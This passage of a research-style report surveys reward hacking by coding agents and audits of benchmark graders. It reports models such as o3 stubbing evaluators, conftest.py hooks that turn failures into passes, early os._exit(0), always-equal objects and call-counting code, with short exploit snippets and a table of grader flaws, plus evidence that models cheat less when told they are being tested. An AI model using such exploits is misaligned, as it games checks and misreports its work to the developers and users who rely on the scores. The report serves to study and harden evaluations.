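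Code that runs in the same process as the scorer can also read the correct answer. In another of METR's tasks, o3 had to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. Its code searched the call stack for the reference result, which the scorer had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled the synchronisation that the scorer needed to measure the running time, so the routine appeared almost infinitely fast.

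FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to write and modify programs that solve mathematical problems, and keeps the ones that score best. It therefore isn't a coding agent in the sense used here, but its evaluator had the same weakness. Alex Novikov, one of its researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the system found where in memory the reference answer was stored and changed it to something easier to match. Other programs altered the inputs they received, or returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary ones. Novikov gave no rates for these exploits, but thought that judging model-written code by executing it was "particularly prone to reward hacking".

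### Replacing the function that does the checking

An agent can also replace the code that carries out the comparison without changing the comparison itself. In Python, any code can reassign a function in a module that its process has loaded. This is called monkey-patching, and programmers often use it in tests, for instance to replace a function that would send a real email.

In a METR task based on programming-contest problems, o3 replaced the evaluator with a stub, a minimal stand-in meant to always report success. It then submitted a trivial Rust program for each problem. The first stub failed because the scoring script needed the evaluator to be an asynchronous function, and o3 had written an ordinary one. o3 identified the mismatch and rewrote the stub so that every evaluation would pass immediately and the reported accuracy would always be 1.0.

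The broken stub shows why the success rate q can fall below 1 even if the flaw in the grader never changes. It also shows why q may recover within a single run, since an agent that can run the scoring script and read the error message can debug an exploit like any other code.

An agent can use an official pytest feature for the same purpose. Pytest automatically loads any file called `conftest.py` in the test folder. The file can contain hooks, which are functions that pytest calls at fixed points during a run. One hook can modify the report on each test before pytest counts the failures. Developers might use it to attach a screenshot to the report of a failed test.

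Hu and colleagues include a hostile version among the three exploits they study. Suppose `median` returns 3 instead of 2.5. The assertion throws an error, and pytest creates a report marking the test as "failed". The hook changes "failed" to "passed". Pytest then counts no failures, prints a clean summary and exits with code 0. This works in the grader that Hu and colleagues examined because pytest runs in the directory that holds the submission's files.

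Agents may be more likely to cheat when they can read the scoring code. METR found reward hacking of some kind in 0.7% of o3's runs on the HCAST tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks in which the model could see the entire scoring function. METR suggests that seeing the function made it easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and they ran in different agent software, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from the visible code.

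### Exiting before the first check

A grader that reads only the exit code relies on a further assumption, that the process ended because pytest had finished. The operating system passes on whatever number the process ended with, and the agent's code can end the process itself:

```python
import os
os._exit(0)

def median(values):
    return 0
```

The harness starts pytest as a new process. Pytest opens the test file, which begins by importing `median` from the agent's file. To do that, Python runs the agent's file from the top, and the second line ends the pytest process with code 0 before `median` is defined or any test runs. The harness receives the same exit code it would have received if all ten tests had passed.

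The test scripts in *SWE-Factory* are no safer, because they keep running after pytest exits and print the 0 where the grader looks for the exit code.

Python programs usually exit with `sys.exit(0)`, which raises an exception. If the agent's code calls it during a test, pytest catches the exception and marks the test as failed. `os._exit(0)` ends the process without raising an exception or running the usual cleanup, so pytest can't mark the test as failed. If a harness runs the checks as a plain Python script and nothing catches the exception, `sys.exit(0)` is enough.

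Exiting this early is easy to spot because the log contains no result for any test. *SWE-bench* counts a test that is missing from the log as failed, so the exploit would not work there. An agent could let the tests run and still fake the exit code by registering a function that runs when Python shuts down. The tests would fail as normal, and the function would then change the exit code from 1 to 0. The log would show the failures, but a grader that checks only the exit code would record a pass.

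The exploits in this section can all produce exit code 0, but they leave different traces in the log:

| What the agent does | What happens to the failing check | Result in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the expected value | It runs and passes | Passed |
| Adds a skip marker | It doesn't run | Skipped |
| Deletes the test | It doesn't run | Missing |
| Returns an always-equal object | It runs and passes | Passed |
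| Changes reports through `conftest.py` | It runs and fails | Passed |
| Exits during import | It doesn't run | Missing |

A grader that requires a "passed" line for every test on a fixed list would therefore catch the skipped test, the deleted test and the early exit, but not the other three.

### Why the task doesn't matter

The always-equal object contains nothing specific to medians. With the function renamed, the same five lines would pass a test of a function that sorts names or converts dates, as long as the test compares the returned value with `==`. The early exit only requires that the tests import the file.

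In the formula for hard-coding, the score depended on whether the submitted function g agrees with the correct function f. What the grader actually computes is the result of Python's `==`, which can be written as eq:

$$\hat{S}(g) = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{x \in V} \mathrm{eq}(g(x), f(x)).$$

For an ordinary number, eq is 1 if the two values are equal and 0 if they aren't, but for an always-equal object it is 1 whatever f(x) is. The sum is then |V|, the number of visible inputs, and the score is 1 regardless of the correct function f or the choice of inputs. If the grader drew ten new lists for every run, the table from the previous section would almost certainly fail, but the always-equal object would still score ten out of ten.

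These exploits depend on how the grader works. Overriding equality is useless if the grader compares printed output, because the grader then never receives an object from the program. Exiting early is useless if the grader checks the log for each test. Edits to test files require varying amounts of knowledge about the task. To change an expected value, the agent has to know which test fails and what its broken code returns. Excluding all the troublesome tests through a settings file takes less knowledge, and adding a `conftest.py` hook that turns every failure into a pass takes none.

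Hu and colleagues built a stricter grader for their audits. It doesn't use pytest, so it never loads `conftest.py`. It runs the submission in a separate process, calls the function directly, converts the returned value to text and compares that text with the expected output. A submission that exits early fails because it returns no value. An always-equal object fails too, because its text doesn't match an expected output such as "2.5". An agent could define the object's text form, but the text would have to be the right answer to each test, which would amount to hard-coding. Some of the models that Hu and colleagues trained did pass the strict grader, mainly by hard-coding the test cases.

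In another experiment, Hu and colleagues tested almost directly whether the exploits carry over from task to task. They used two models that had learned to hack during training, one that mostly used `conftest.py` hooks and one that mostly exited early. They gave these models' submissions to other models as reference code. The submissions came from other tasks or earlier exchanges, so their solutions were of little direct use, but the exploits still worked.

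| Share of submissions that were confirmed hacks, after ten examples | Examples mostly with `conftest.py` hooks | Examples mostly with early exits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Each of these submissions earned the score from the pytest grader without solving its task. The percentages combine the attempt rate and the success rate. The differences between models probably reflect the attempt rate more, since GPT-5.5 is certainly capable of copying a short file.

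Hu and colleagues think the form of the code helps explain why the hooks spread so much more readily. A `conftest.py` file looks like reusable test infrastructure, whereas a bare call that ends the process has no apparent connection to the task. But the two sets of examples also came from different models, which may account for some of the difference.

In a further experiment on hard tasks, Hu and colleagues had a chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro copies write code, and each copy was given the previous copy's passing submissions as references. Only the first copy was given examples from the original hacking model. Further along the chain, early exits became more common, and the justifications that came with them became more frequent and more persuasive.

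## How often graders contain such flaws

An exploit works only if the grader has the flaw it targets. Auditors can look for these flaws by reading the grader's code or by telling an agent to cheat, so they can measure how common the flaws are even if no agent has already used them.

### Auditing whole benchmarks

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) audits ten popular agent benchmarks with BenchJack, a system that takes a coding agent (here Claude Code) through three stages. The agent first works out how an evaluation starts, which code computes the score, and where output from the model under test reaches that code. It then searches for eight patterns of flaw drawn from published cases of reward hacking, and lists the tasks that each flaw affects. Finally, it writes and runs an exploit, aiming for the highest possible score without solving any task.

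The exploit has to go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model being tested. It also can't change the benchmark's code before the evaluation starts. Without these rules, the agent could edit the scoring script in advance, which wouldn't show that the benchmark is flawed.

| Flaw pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent and the grader share an environment | On SWE-bench Verified, a `conftest.py` file in the submitted patch can change the test reports |
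| The agent can reach the answers | NetArena's public repository contains the answers to 5,000 questions |
| The grader runs the agent's output as code | AgentBench passes some submitted answers to Python's `eval` function |
| The agent's answer can instruct a judge model | WebArena pastes the answer into the judge's prompt without marking where it begins and ends |
| Text matching is too loose | On many WebArena tasks, one answer listing the numbers from 0 to 999, "yes" and "no" is enough |
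| The scoring logic has gaps | If scoring causes an error in MLE-bench, the missing score doesn't count as a failure |
| The grader trusts output the agent can alter | FrontierSWE reads the score from a file that the agent can write in advance |
| The agent has unnecessary permissions | An AgentBench container runs with full administrator rights |

BenchJack produced a working exploit for each of the ten benchmarks and scored close to full marks on nine of them. It scored under 90% on the tenth, AgentBench, because the tasks there differ widely.

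A nine-line `conftest.py` hook like the one Hu and colleagues studied defeated SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 *SWE-bench* tasks that developers screened by hand. Before scoring, the harness restores the test files that the maintainers' fix had changed, but it leaves other new files, including the hook, in place.

BenchJack also listed 219 separate flaws across the ten benchmarks. This count is harder to interpret than the count of working exploits, because some flaws are harmless by themselves. Internet access, for example, helps an agent cheat only if there is something useful to find online.

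### Structural flaws

Most of the 219 flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. For example, a missing test affects only the task it should have checked, while a harness that loads the agent's `conftest.py` affects every task.

Here, a flaw is structural if it lies in a component that every attempt shares. The earlier `median` tests that used only ascending lists are an example, since every agent that attempts the task gets the same tests. Often the component also serves every task, as a harness does, so one exploit can work across the whole benchmark. A test that occasionally passes because of a timing accident doesn't have a structural flaw in this sense, since another attempt may well get the correct result.

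*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that affects every task in KernelBench, a benchmark where agents write fast routines for graphics processors. The tasks share a harness that times each routine with an ordinary Python clock function. If the agent's code replaces that function with one that always returns zero, the harness reports an infinite speedup.

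The number of flaws in a benchmark can be a poor measure of how many of its tasks are exposed. On SWE-bench Verified, 50 flaws that each affected a single task would expose at most 10% of the tasks, while the one `conftest.py` flaw exposes nearly all of them. Wang and colleagues found relatively few cases where the agent and grader shared an environment, but these tended to affect every task. They found more gaps in the scoring logic, which usually needed a separate exploit for each task.

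The researchers then had a second coding agent patch each benchmark. The original exploits almost completely stopped working, but when BenchJack audited the patched versions, it found new ones. The share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, were still highly vulnerable. Wang and colleagues blame the design of these benchmarks, which run the submission and the grader in the same place, so blocking one route leaves others open.

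Repeated patching worked much better on the four benchmarks with sounder designs (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro). Within three rounds, the share of hackable tasks fell from near 100%, or somewhat less for AgentBench, to under 10%. On WebArena and OSWorld it reached zero, meaning that BenchJack could no longer find an exploit, though a better attacker might. A low rate also doesn't show that the patched grader still accepts honest solutions.

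### The rate depends on the attacker

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks. *Every Benchmark is Broken* reports that they received an average of three hours of human review each. Three audits have nevertheless found the benchmark hackable, at very different rates.

Zhong and colleagues told three leading models to pass hidden tests without solving the task. The models managed this on 13 of the 89 tasks (15%). Across five collections of command-line tasks, they succeeded on 323 of 1,968 (16%). A language-model judge decided which passing runs were hacks, and the researchers found no false positives when they checked 49 of the hackable tasks by hand.

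*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with several of the same researchers, puts the figures at 47 of 89 (53%) and 409 of 1,860 (22%). Both papers report 3,632 successful hacks, so the difference probably comes from how they counted tasks that appear in more than one collection. BenchJack, which could read the grader's code, reached a rate close to 100%.

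Being able to read the harness code can make it much easier for attackers to find exploits. On one KernelBench task, attackers with access to the code noticed that the harness calculates speedup by dividing the reference program's running time by the submission's. Two of them made the reference program slower, and the harness reported a speedup of 93,862 times. In 49 attempts without access to the code, no attacker found this exploit.

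### Tests that accept wrong patches

A grader can have weak tests even when the agent cannot access the scoring process. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) defines an exploit as a patch that passes the tests but behaves differently from the reference patch (the maintainers' own fix). A task is hackable if its tests accept at least one such patch.

For each of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Rajan asked a model for up to three patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue. The model received the issue, the tests that a fix must turn from failing to passing, and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, which it was told not to submit. Rajan ran each patch in its task's own environment and compared each passing patch with the reference patch, first line by line and then by running both. For the second comparison, another model wrote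 a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan ran the script twice on the reference patch, to exclude inputs whose results varied, and once on each passing patch.

| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Tasks where the behaviour differed on an input stated in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

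The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three runs. Some patches are plain special-casing. One checks the call stack for two test functions and applies the fix only inside them. Another returns the hard-coded text `memoryview` for every input of that type.

Comparing passing patches with the reference patch removed some false alarms. Sonnet 4 got patches past the tests on 14 tasks, but on three the only passing patches were the correct fix. Sonnet 5.5 submitted the correct fix as an exploit more often when it couldn't see the reference patch, and 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" matched the real fix. If a bug needs only a one-line change, that change is often the easiest way to pass the tests.

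The definition is still too broad, because a patch can differ from the maintainers' fix and be just as good. The last column is stricter and probably closer to what most people would call a wrong patch. The sample is also small and comes from only two projects, Django and Astropy.

If weak tests let wrong patches through, agents should pass hackable tasks more often. Rajan checked this with 134 public submissions to SWE-bench. They passed the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had hacked in its first run 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks that people had rated equally difficult. But most of this gap arises because some tasks are easier to pass, honestly or otherwise. The gap was almost the same, at 27.1 points, for the 32 tasks on which Sonnet 5.5 had got any patch past the tests, which included all 28 hackable ones. The higher pass rate on hackable tasks therefore isn't strong evidence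 that the submissions benefited from the flaws.

To separate the two explanations, Rajan compared the hackable tasks with random sets of tasks that the attacker could pass. With one run of the attacker, the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.09). With three runs pooled, it was clearer (p = 0.014), though 35 of the 39 passable tasks were hackable, leaving only four for comparison. Weak tests may have raised the scores a little, but the 28.6 points don't measure how much.

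Rajan also asked language models to repair the weak tests. One model wrote new tests to block the exploits, and another judged whether each test would work. The judge approved 92 tests. Running the tests settled 61 of these verdicts, and the judge was wrong on 30 of the 61. In 14 cases the new test failed on the reference patch, so it would have rejected correct work, and in the other 16 the exploit still passed.

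Rajan could remove the first kind of error by running every new test on the reference patch before the judge saw it. In the runs with this safeguard, the judge was still wrong on 16 of the 42 verdicts that could be checked. In the run without it, the judge marked seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one. The first version of Rajan's audit relied on such verdicts and counted nine of 11 tasks as repaired.

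Newer benchmarks vary in how often their graders can be exploited. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing tasks for its second version, but Rajan still found exploits for 23 of 100 sampled tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, the same kind of attack worked on only 2 of 62 tasks, and it required the attacker to have read the tests. For these benchmarks, Rajan counted an exploit only if it failed an additional test that the reference solution passed.

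### Looking for exploits before training

A flaw in a training environment can teach a model to cheat, so some developers now search for exploits before training starts. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a family of models, describes a "hack agent" dedicated to this search.

In early experiments, Xiaomi's models had often found the official fix for a bug instead of writing their own. One installed a newer version of pytest and read the corrected code. The company removed leftover files that could reveal solutions, deleted later commits from the projects' histories and restricted network access. It then gave the hack agent examples of known exploits and told it to look for these and new ones.

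The agent found many exploits that Xiaomi hadn't seen in training and that its clean-up had missed. Xiaomi fixed them and ran the agent again, which turned up more weaknesses. It repeated this process until the agent couldn't find a working exploit in any environment. Xiaomi doesn't say how many exploits the agent found or how many environments they affected, so we can't calculate a rate from its account.

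For tasks with a reference patch, Xiaomi also ran the tests eight times and required the same results each time. This check catches tests that pass or fail at random, but it would have missed these structural flaws because they give the same wrong result on every run.

Xiaomi kept checking for hacks during training, because a model may learn shortcuts that the hack agent never tried. It audited records of the model's attempts and gave confirmed hacks zero reward.

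### Do ordinary agents use these flaws?

Ordinary agents may never use the exploit an auditor finds. BenchJack reads the grader's code and has instructions to cheat, while an agent in a normal evaluation is trying to fix a bug and may know nothing about the harness. An audit shows that some exploit has a high success rate q, but its attempt rate p could still be close to zero.

The best evidence for this objection comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which searched records of its own past evaluations for cheating (Hamin and Edelman, 2025). CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that three language models read each record, along with the intended solution and examples of what to look for, and scored it for cheating. People then checked the successful cases.

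CAISI defines cheating by what the evaluator meant to measure, regardless of whether the model broke an explicit rule or knew that its solution was unwelcome.

| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Share of runs that succeeded this way |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Looking up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gaming the tests | 0.2% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Finding answers online | 0.3% |
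| CVE-Bench (attacks on vulnerable software) | Crashing the server by other means | 4.8% |

These figures are lower bounds because the reviewers may have missed cases, but those for SWE-bench Verified are still far below BenchJack's near-perfect score. CAISI ran five models once each on 498 tasks. o4-mini gamed the tests on five tasks by removing checks from the code or adding special cases, and o3 looked up newer code on two. None of these seven successful exploits used a `conftest.py` hook, which would have worked on almost every task.

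Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones across CAISI's benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, all five models edited test files on at least one task, but the harness restored the files before scoring. The low success rates therefore partly reflect which exploits the agents chose, and more attempts would probably have succeeded if the grader had not restored the files.

In one CVE-Bench task, the agent has to crash a server through a particular vulnerability, but GPT-4o sent the server a continuous stream of random data until it stopped responding. This passed because the grader checked only whether the server was down. Several models found unintended solutions to the same few tasks. The flaws were easy to find without reading any grading code, since overloading a server is an obvious way to crash it.

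Other ordinary agents have relied heavily on such flaws. According to Wang and colleagues, IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a reported SWE-bench score of 81.4%, got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying official fixes from the projects' histories. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity Update* also reports reward hacking in submissions to the benchmark's public ranking, most often by agents that looked up solutions online.

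Wrong patches can also get into training data without anyone trying to attack the tests. Rajan examined 873 patches from a public collection of agent runs that other researchers had used to train a coding model. All had passed their tests, and none was a copy of the reference fix. On inputs described in the issue, 169 (19.4%) behaved differently from that fix. A model reviewer judged 60 of these (6.9% of the 873) to be wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. One wrong patch identified the random seeds that the tests used and returned stored answers for them. Changing the sampling seed would not have affected it, because the tests fixed the seeds it relied on.

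Estimates of how often wrong patches pass depend heavily on what counts as wrong. On DeepSWE, a benchmark with tests written specially for it, Rajan confirmed 12 wrong patches among 1,344 passing ones (0.9%), while Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of the passing runs they examined. Rajan's figure is a lower bound, because a patch counted as wrong only if it differed on a requirement stated in the task and failed several model reviews. Yao and colleagues also counted requirements that the task only implied, and they examined different models and runs. On SWE-bench Verified they rejected 7.6%, which is far above CAISI's rates but includes honest mistakes.

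*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) warns that better agents may discover opportunities to cheat that didn't matter when a benchmark was new. Rajan's results support this, since the newer attacker hacked more than twice as many tasks with the same prompt.

Training also gives agents many more chances to find a flaw than an evaluation does. Each step of MiMo-V2.6's training used about 25,000 attempts. If a model tried an exploit in one of every 10,000 attempts, the exploit would appear two or three times per step, and a grader with the matching flaw would reward it each time.

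## Repeated attempts, reworded prompts and different models

After training, an agent may face the same flawed grader thousands of times, in separate conversations and under different instructions. How often it exploits the flaw then depends mostly on its attempt rate p. Researchers can study this by keeping the tests fixed and changing the sampling seed, the prompt or the model. Tasks with no honest solution are especially useful because a pass is almost certainly a hack, so researchers don't have to guess the agent's intentions.

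### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made impossible tasks from two existing benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, by having Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests in one of two ways. In the one-off variant, a single expected value is wrong, so a test of `median` might expect 3 instead of 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. In the conflicting variant, the correct test stays and a contradictory copy is added, so the function would have to return both 2.5 and 3 for the same list.

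In either variant, a correct solution fails at least one test. The prompt tells the agent to prioritize the written task over the tests and not to modify them. The agent can still read and edit the test files, and it gets up to ten submissions, with feedback on failed tests. The benchmark's cheating rate is the share of these impossible tasks that the agent passes.

For the repository tasks, the researchers ran the altered tests on the maintainers' fix and on the unfixed code, and threw out any task where either passed. This left 349 tasks in each variant. The 103 contest problems had no standard solutions, so the researchers didn't check them this way.

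On the one-off repository tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 48%. On the conflicting repository tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. The models cheated far less on contest problems under the same kind of strict prompt. GPT-5 passed only three of the 103 one-off contest problems (2.9%).

The conflicting variant rules out the simplest exploit. A lookup table can store one wrong answer, but it can't return two different answers for the same list. Some agents got around this by counting calls:

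```python
calls = 0

def median(values):
    global calls
    calls += 1
    return 2.5 if calls == 1 else 3
```

Code that changes its answer on the second call can pass both a correct test and a contradictory one, as long as the correct test runs first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this with a test of Django's MySQL code, returning a different database name on the second call. The trick works on every run because the harness always makes the calls in the same order. If the two checks were in separate tests, running the tests in random order would break it about half the time.

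Agents also edited the tests, special-cased them, or overrode the equality operator. GPT-5 wrote a class that compared equal to any string, and it explained in a comment that some tests expected "flexible equality". On the conflicting repository tasks, GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of their cheats, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats. Changing the model can therefore change which exploit an agent uses as well as how often it cheats.

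The cheating rate is p × q, since an agent that tries to cheat but still fails a test counts as clean. This may explain why Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones, even though Anthropic found that special-casing tended to follow several failed attempts at a general solution. Honest attempts always fail on an impossible task, whether the original task was easy or hard. But when the original was hard, a cheat is less likely to earn a pass, because the agent also has to get through all the unaltered tests.

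Calling every pass a cheat is a slight exaggeration. In one Astropy task, an error message should name a missing attribute, `random_attr`, instead of the property that tried to use it, `prop`. The altered test requires the message to match both names. Pytest looks for each name anywhere in the message, so an agent could pass by writing an error that mentions both, which some users might prefer. Such cases are probably rare, since hardly any runs passed when the researchers hid the tests from the agents. Most of the runs that did pass seemed to use solutions written to cope with unexpected tests.

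### Rewording the instructions

Zhong and colleagues developed their strict prompt to minimise cheating and compared it with three looser ones on the conflicting contest problems. All four prompts banned changes to the tests.

| Prompt | What it adds to the ban on editing tests | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Implement the function and pass all tests | Over 85% | Over 85% |
| B | Implement the function | Over 85% | Over 85% |
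| D | Stop and explain if a test is flawed, and don't shape the code to pass it | 1% | 33% |

(Prompt C asked the agent to point out flawed tests and to value correctness above passing them, but didn't tell it to stop.)

GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1%. If the success rate q is the same under both prompts, it cancels out of the comparison:

$$\frac{h_1}{h_2} = \frac{p_1 q}{p_2 q} = \frac{p_1}{p_2},$$

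where h is the share of runs that the agent hacks. The strict prompt would then have made attempts about 92 times rarer. This is only approximate, because an agent may switch to a less reliable exploit when the prompt bans its favourite. But the tests were the same throughout, and the harness never reads the prompt.

The same change of wording had much less effect on the repository tasks. Going from a loose prompt to the strict one cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 66% to 54%, and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. A developer who had tuned the prompt on contest problems would have expected a much larger drop.

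Sensitivity to wording also varies by task in other settings. Palisade Research, which studies risky behaviour in AI systems, built a test in which an agent has to beat a strong chess engine. Models from early 2025 couldn't win by playing well, but they could access the game's files and change the position on the board. Researchers later adapted this test as one of four short scenarios and added a different sentence to the prompt each time. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent hacked the game.

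| Sentence added to the prompt | o3 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 16% |
| "Please win at all costs" | 76% | 41% |
| "Please don't modify the board" | 25% | 4% |
| "Please don't manipulate environment intentionally" | 16% | 2% |
| "Please don't cheat" | 12% | 0% |

A two-word instruction plus "please" cut o3's hacks by five-sixths. In another 24% of runs with that instruction, o3 planned or hinted at a hack but didn't carry it out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 didn't hack the game under any of these prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked it only when told to win at all costs, in 4% of runs.

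A second scenario gave almost the opposite result for o3. It adapted one of METR's research tasks, in which the agent has to make a script for fine-tuning a language model run faster. Without an extra sentence, o3 proposed a hack in 98% of its replies, for example by copying the finished reference model instead of training one. It still did so almost every time when the prompt said not to cheat. Only a request that specifically mentioned copying the reference solution made much difference. This scenario asked for a plan and some code in a single reply and ran neither, so it measured attempts alone. (The other two scenarios tested whether models would avoid being shut down.)

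Warnings worked unevenly in Anthropic's tests of its 2026 models. *Reward Hacking* summarizes the tests, giving rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview on impossible coding problems and on impossible tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen.

| Impossible tasks | Model | No warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
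| Using a computer | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Using a computer | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The warning cut Mythos Preview's coding hacks by nearly half but Opus 4.6's by only a sixth. On the computer tasks, Opus 4.6 hacked more often with the warning than without it, though that may well be noise. The coding figures are all multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a set of only 40 runs, and the drop for Opus 4.6 would then be three runs. Even so, these effects are much weaker than the one Anthropic reported in 2025, when a warning cut Claude Sonnet 4's rate from 51% to 7%, so newer models don't necessarily respond better to the same kind of instruction.

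Adding a sentence to a prompt can also change an agent's behaviour even when the sentence contains no request. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a honeypot, an environment designed to tempt an agent into taking a shortcut. Telling Claude Fable 5.2 in the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

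The work took a couple of days and covers one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is real, it complicates every result in this section, because a model that cheats less when it knows it is being tested may also cheat less when it only guesses that it is. A low cheating rate in a published benchmark would then be weaker evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary work.

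### Permission to stop

An agent that must keep submitting solutions to an impossible task can either keep failing or cheat. Letting agents resubmit raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting repository tasks from 33% to 38%, while the pass rate on the ordinary versions rose only from 80% to 83%.

Zhong and colleagues then let agents that found an error in the task end the run at once by submitting the string `flag_for_human_intervention`. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1's rate fell much less. The prompt for these runs had already told agents to stop if a test was flawed, so the extra improvement came from giving them an action that stopped the run.

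Limiting access to the tests also reduced cheating. When agents could read the tests but the harness restored any edited files before scoring, Opus 4.1's usual exploit stopped working and its cheating rate dropped sharply. Restoring the files lowers q for test edits, whatever the agent intends. Special-casing and overridden operators still worked. Hiding the tests stopped nearly all cheating, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks.

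Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested a more elaborate alternative to cheating, a tool for reporting a suspected defect to an independent authority. The tasks were the nine ambiguous problems from *EvilGenie*. Unlike the tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, these have correct solutions, but the grader rejects some valid answers or contains wrong test data.

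Eight models from five companies worked on each problem five times, with a different random seed each time, under five conditions. In the baseline, agents had neither the reporting tool nor any rule against cheating. In the next three, they had the tool, a policy document that banned hard-coding and edits to the test files, or both. In the fifth, the prompt contained a brief instruction not to reward hack, which is probably what most developers would try first.

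| Condition | Runs with reward hacking (of 360) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 23.6% |
| Brief instruction in the prompt | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Policy document | 9.7% |
| Policy document and reporting tool | 5.3% |

Gomez counted a run as hacked if the agent hard-coded an answer or changed the test files, even if its solution was otherwise correct. These figures are therefore close to attempt rates. They are also higher than they would have been for randomly chosen models, because the full trial excluded six models that hacked in fewer than 8% of baseline runs.

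The policy document reduced hard-coding from 50 runs to 12, but reduced tampering with the test files only from 35 to 23, although it banned both. With the reporting tool as well, four cases of hard-coding and 15 of tampering remained. All 19 came from the two Gemini models. Separating those two from the rest, using the shares that Gomez reports, gives a very different picture from the averages:

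| Condition | Two Gemini models (90 runs) | Six other models (270 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40% | 18% |
| Reporting tool | 33% | 9% |
| Policy document | 31% | 3% |
| Both | 21% | 0% |

The same instructions eliminated the behaviour in six models and halved it in two others. In one of those others, Gemini 3.5 Flash, the tool alone and the document alone each raised the rate above its baseline, and the rate fell only when the two were used together.

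The agents probably weren't simply giving up more readily. They solved 52.5% of the problems with both measures and 50.6% without either, judged by independent checks that accepted all valid answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro filed a report in over half its runs and solved about as many problems as before. The reports identified a real defect 99.4% of the time, and caught some that a review of the agents' reasoning and code comments had missed.

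### Running the same task again

A hacking rate averaged over many tasks says little about what will happen if someone reruns one of them. Suppose an agent hacks 7% of runs. If every task carries the same 7% risk, the probability of at least one hack in n independent runs of a task is

$$1 - (1 - 0.07)^n,$$

which is 52% for ten runs and 97% for fifty. But the same average would arise if the agent always hacked 7% of the tasks and never hacked the others. Rerunning a task would then reveal nothing new.

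Gomez's data fall between these extremes. In the baseline condition, eight models each attempted nine problems with five seeds, giving 40 runs per problem. The number of runs with a hack ranged from 1 (2.5%) on one problem to 31 (77.5%) on another. Since every model attempted every problem equally often, the difference comes from the problems themselves. On the problem with the most hacks, an exploit recurred across both seeds and models.

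The range is imprecise because it comes from only nine problems, but it fits Gabor and colleagues' finding that earlier agents hard-coded far more often when the grader was faulty. Gomez also ran nine problems with correct graders as a control, and hacking there was close to zero. Some grader defects seem to lead very different agents to cheat in the same way.

### After another agent has cheated

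Agents increasingly work with a record of what other agents have done, and this record can change their behaviour more than any wording of the rules. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on contest problems from *ImpossibleBench*, each with its design and analysis planned in advance. Every prompt banned special-casing and any changes to the tests or harness, and told the agent to write ABORT if it couldn't complete the task as specified.

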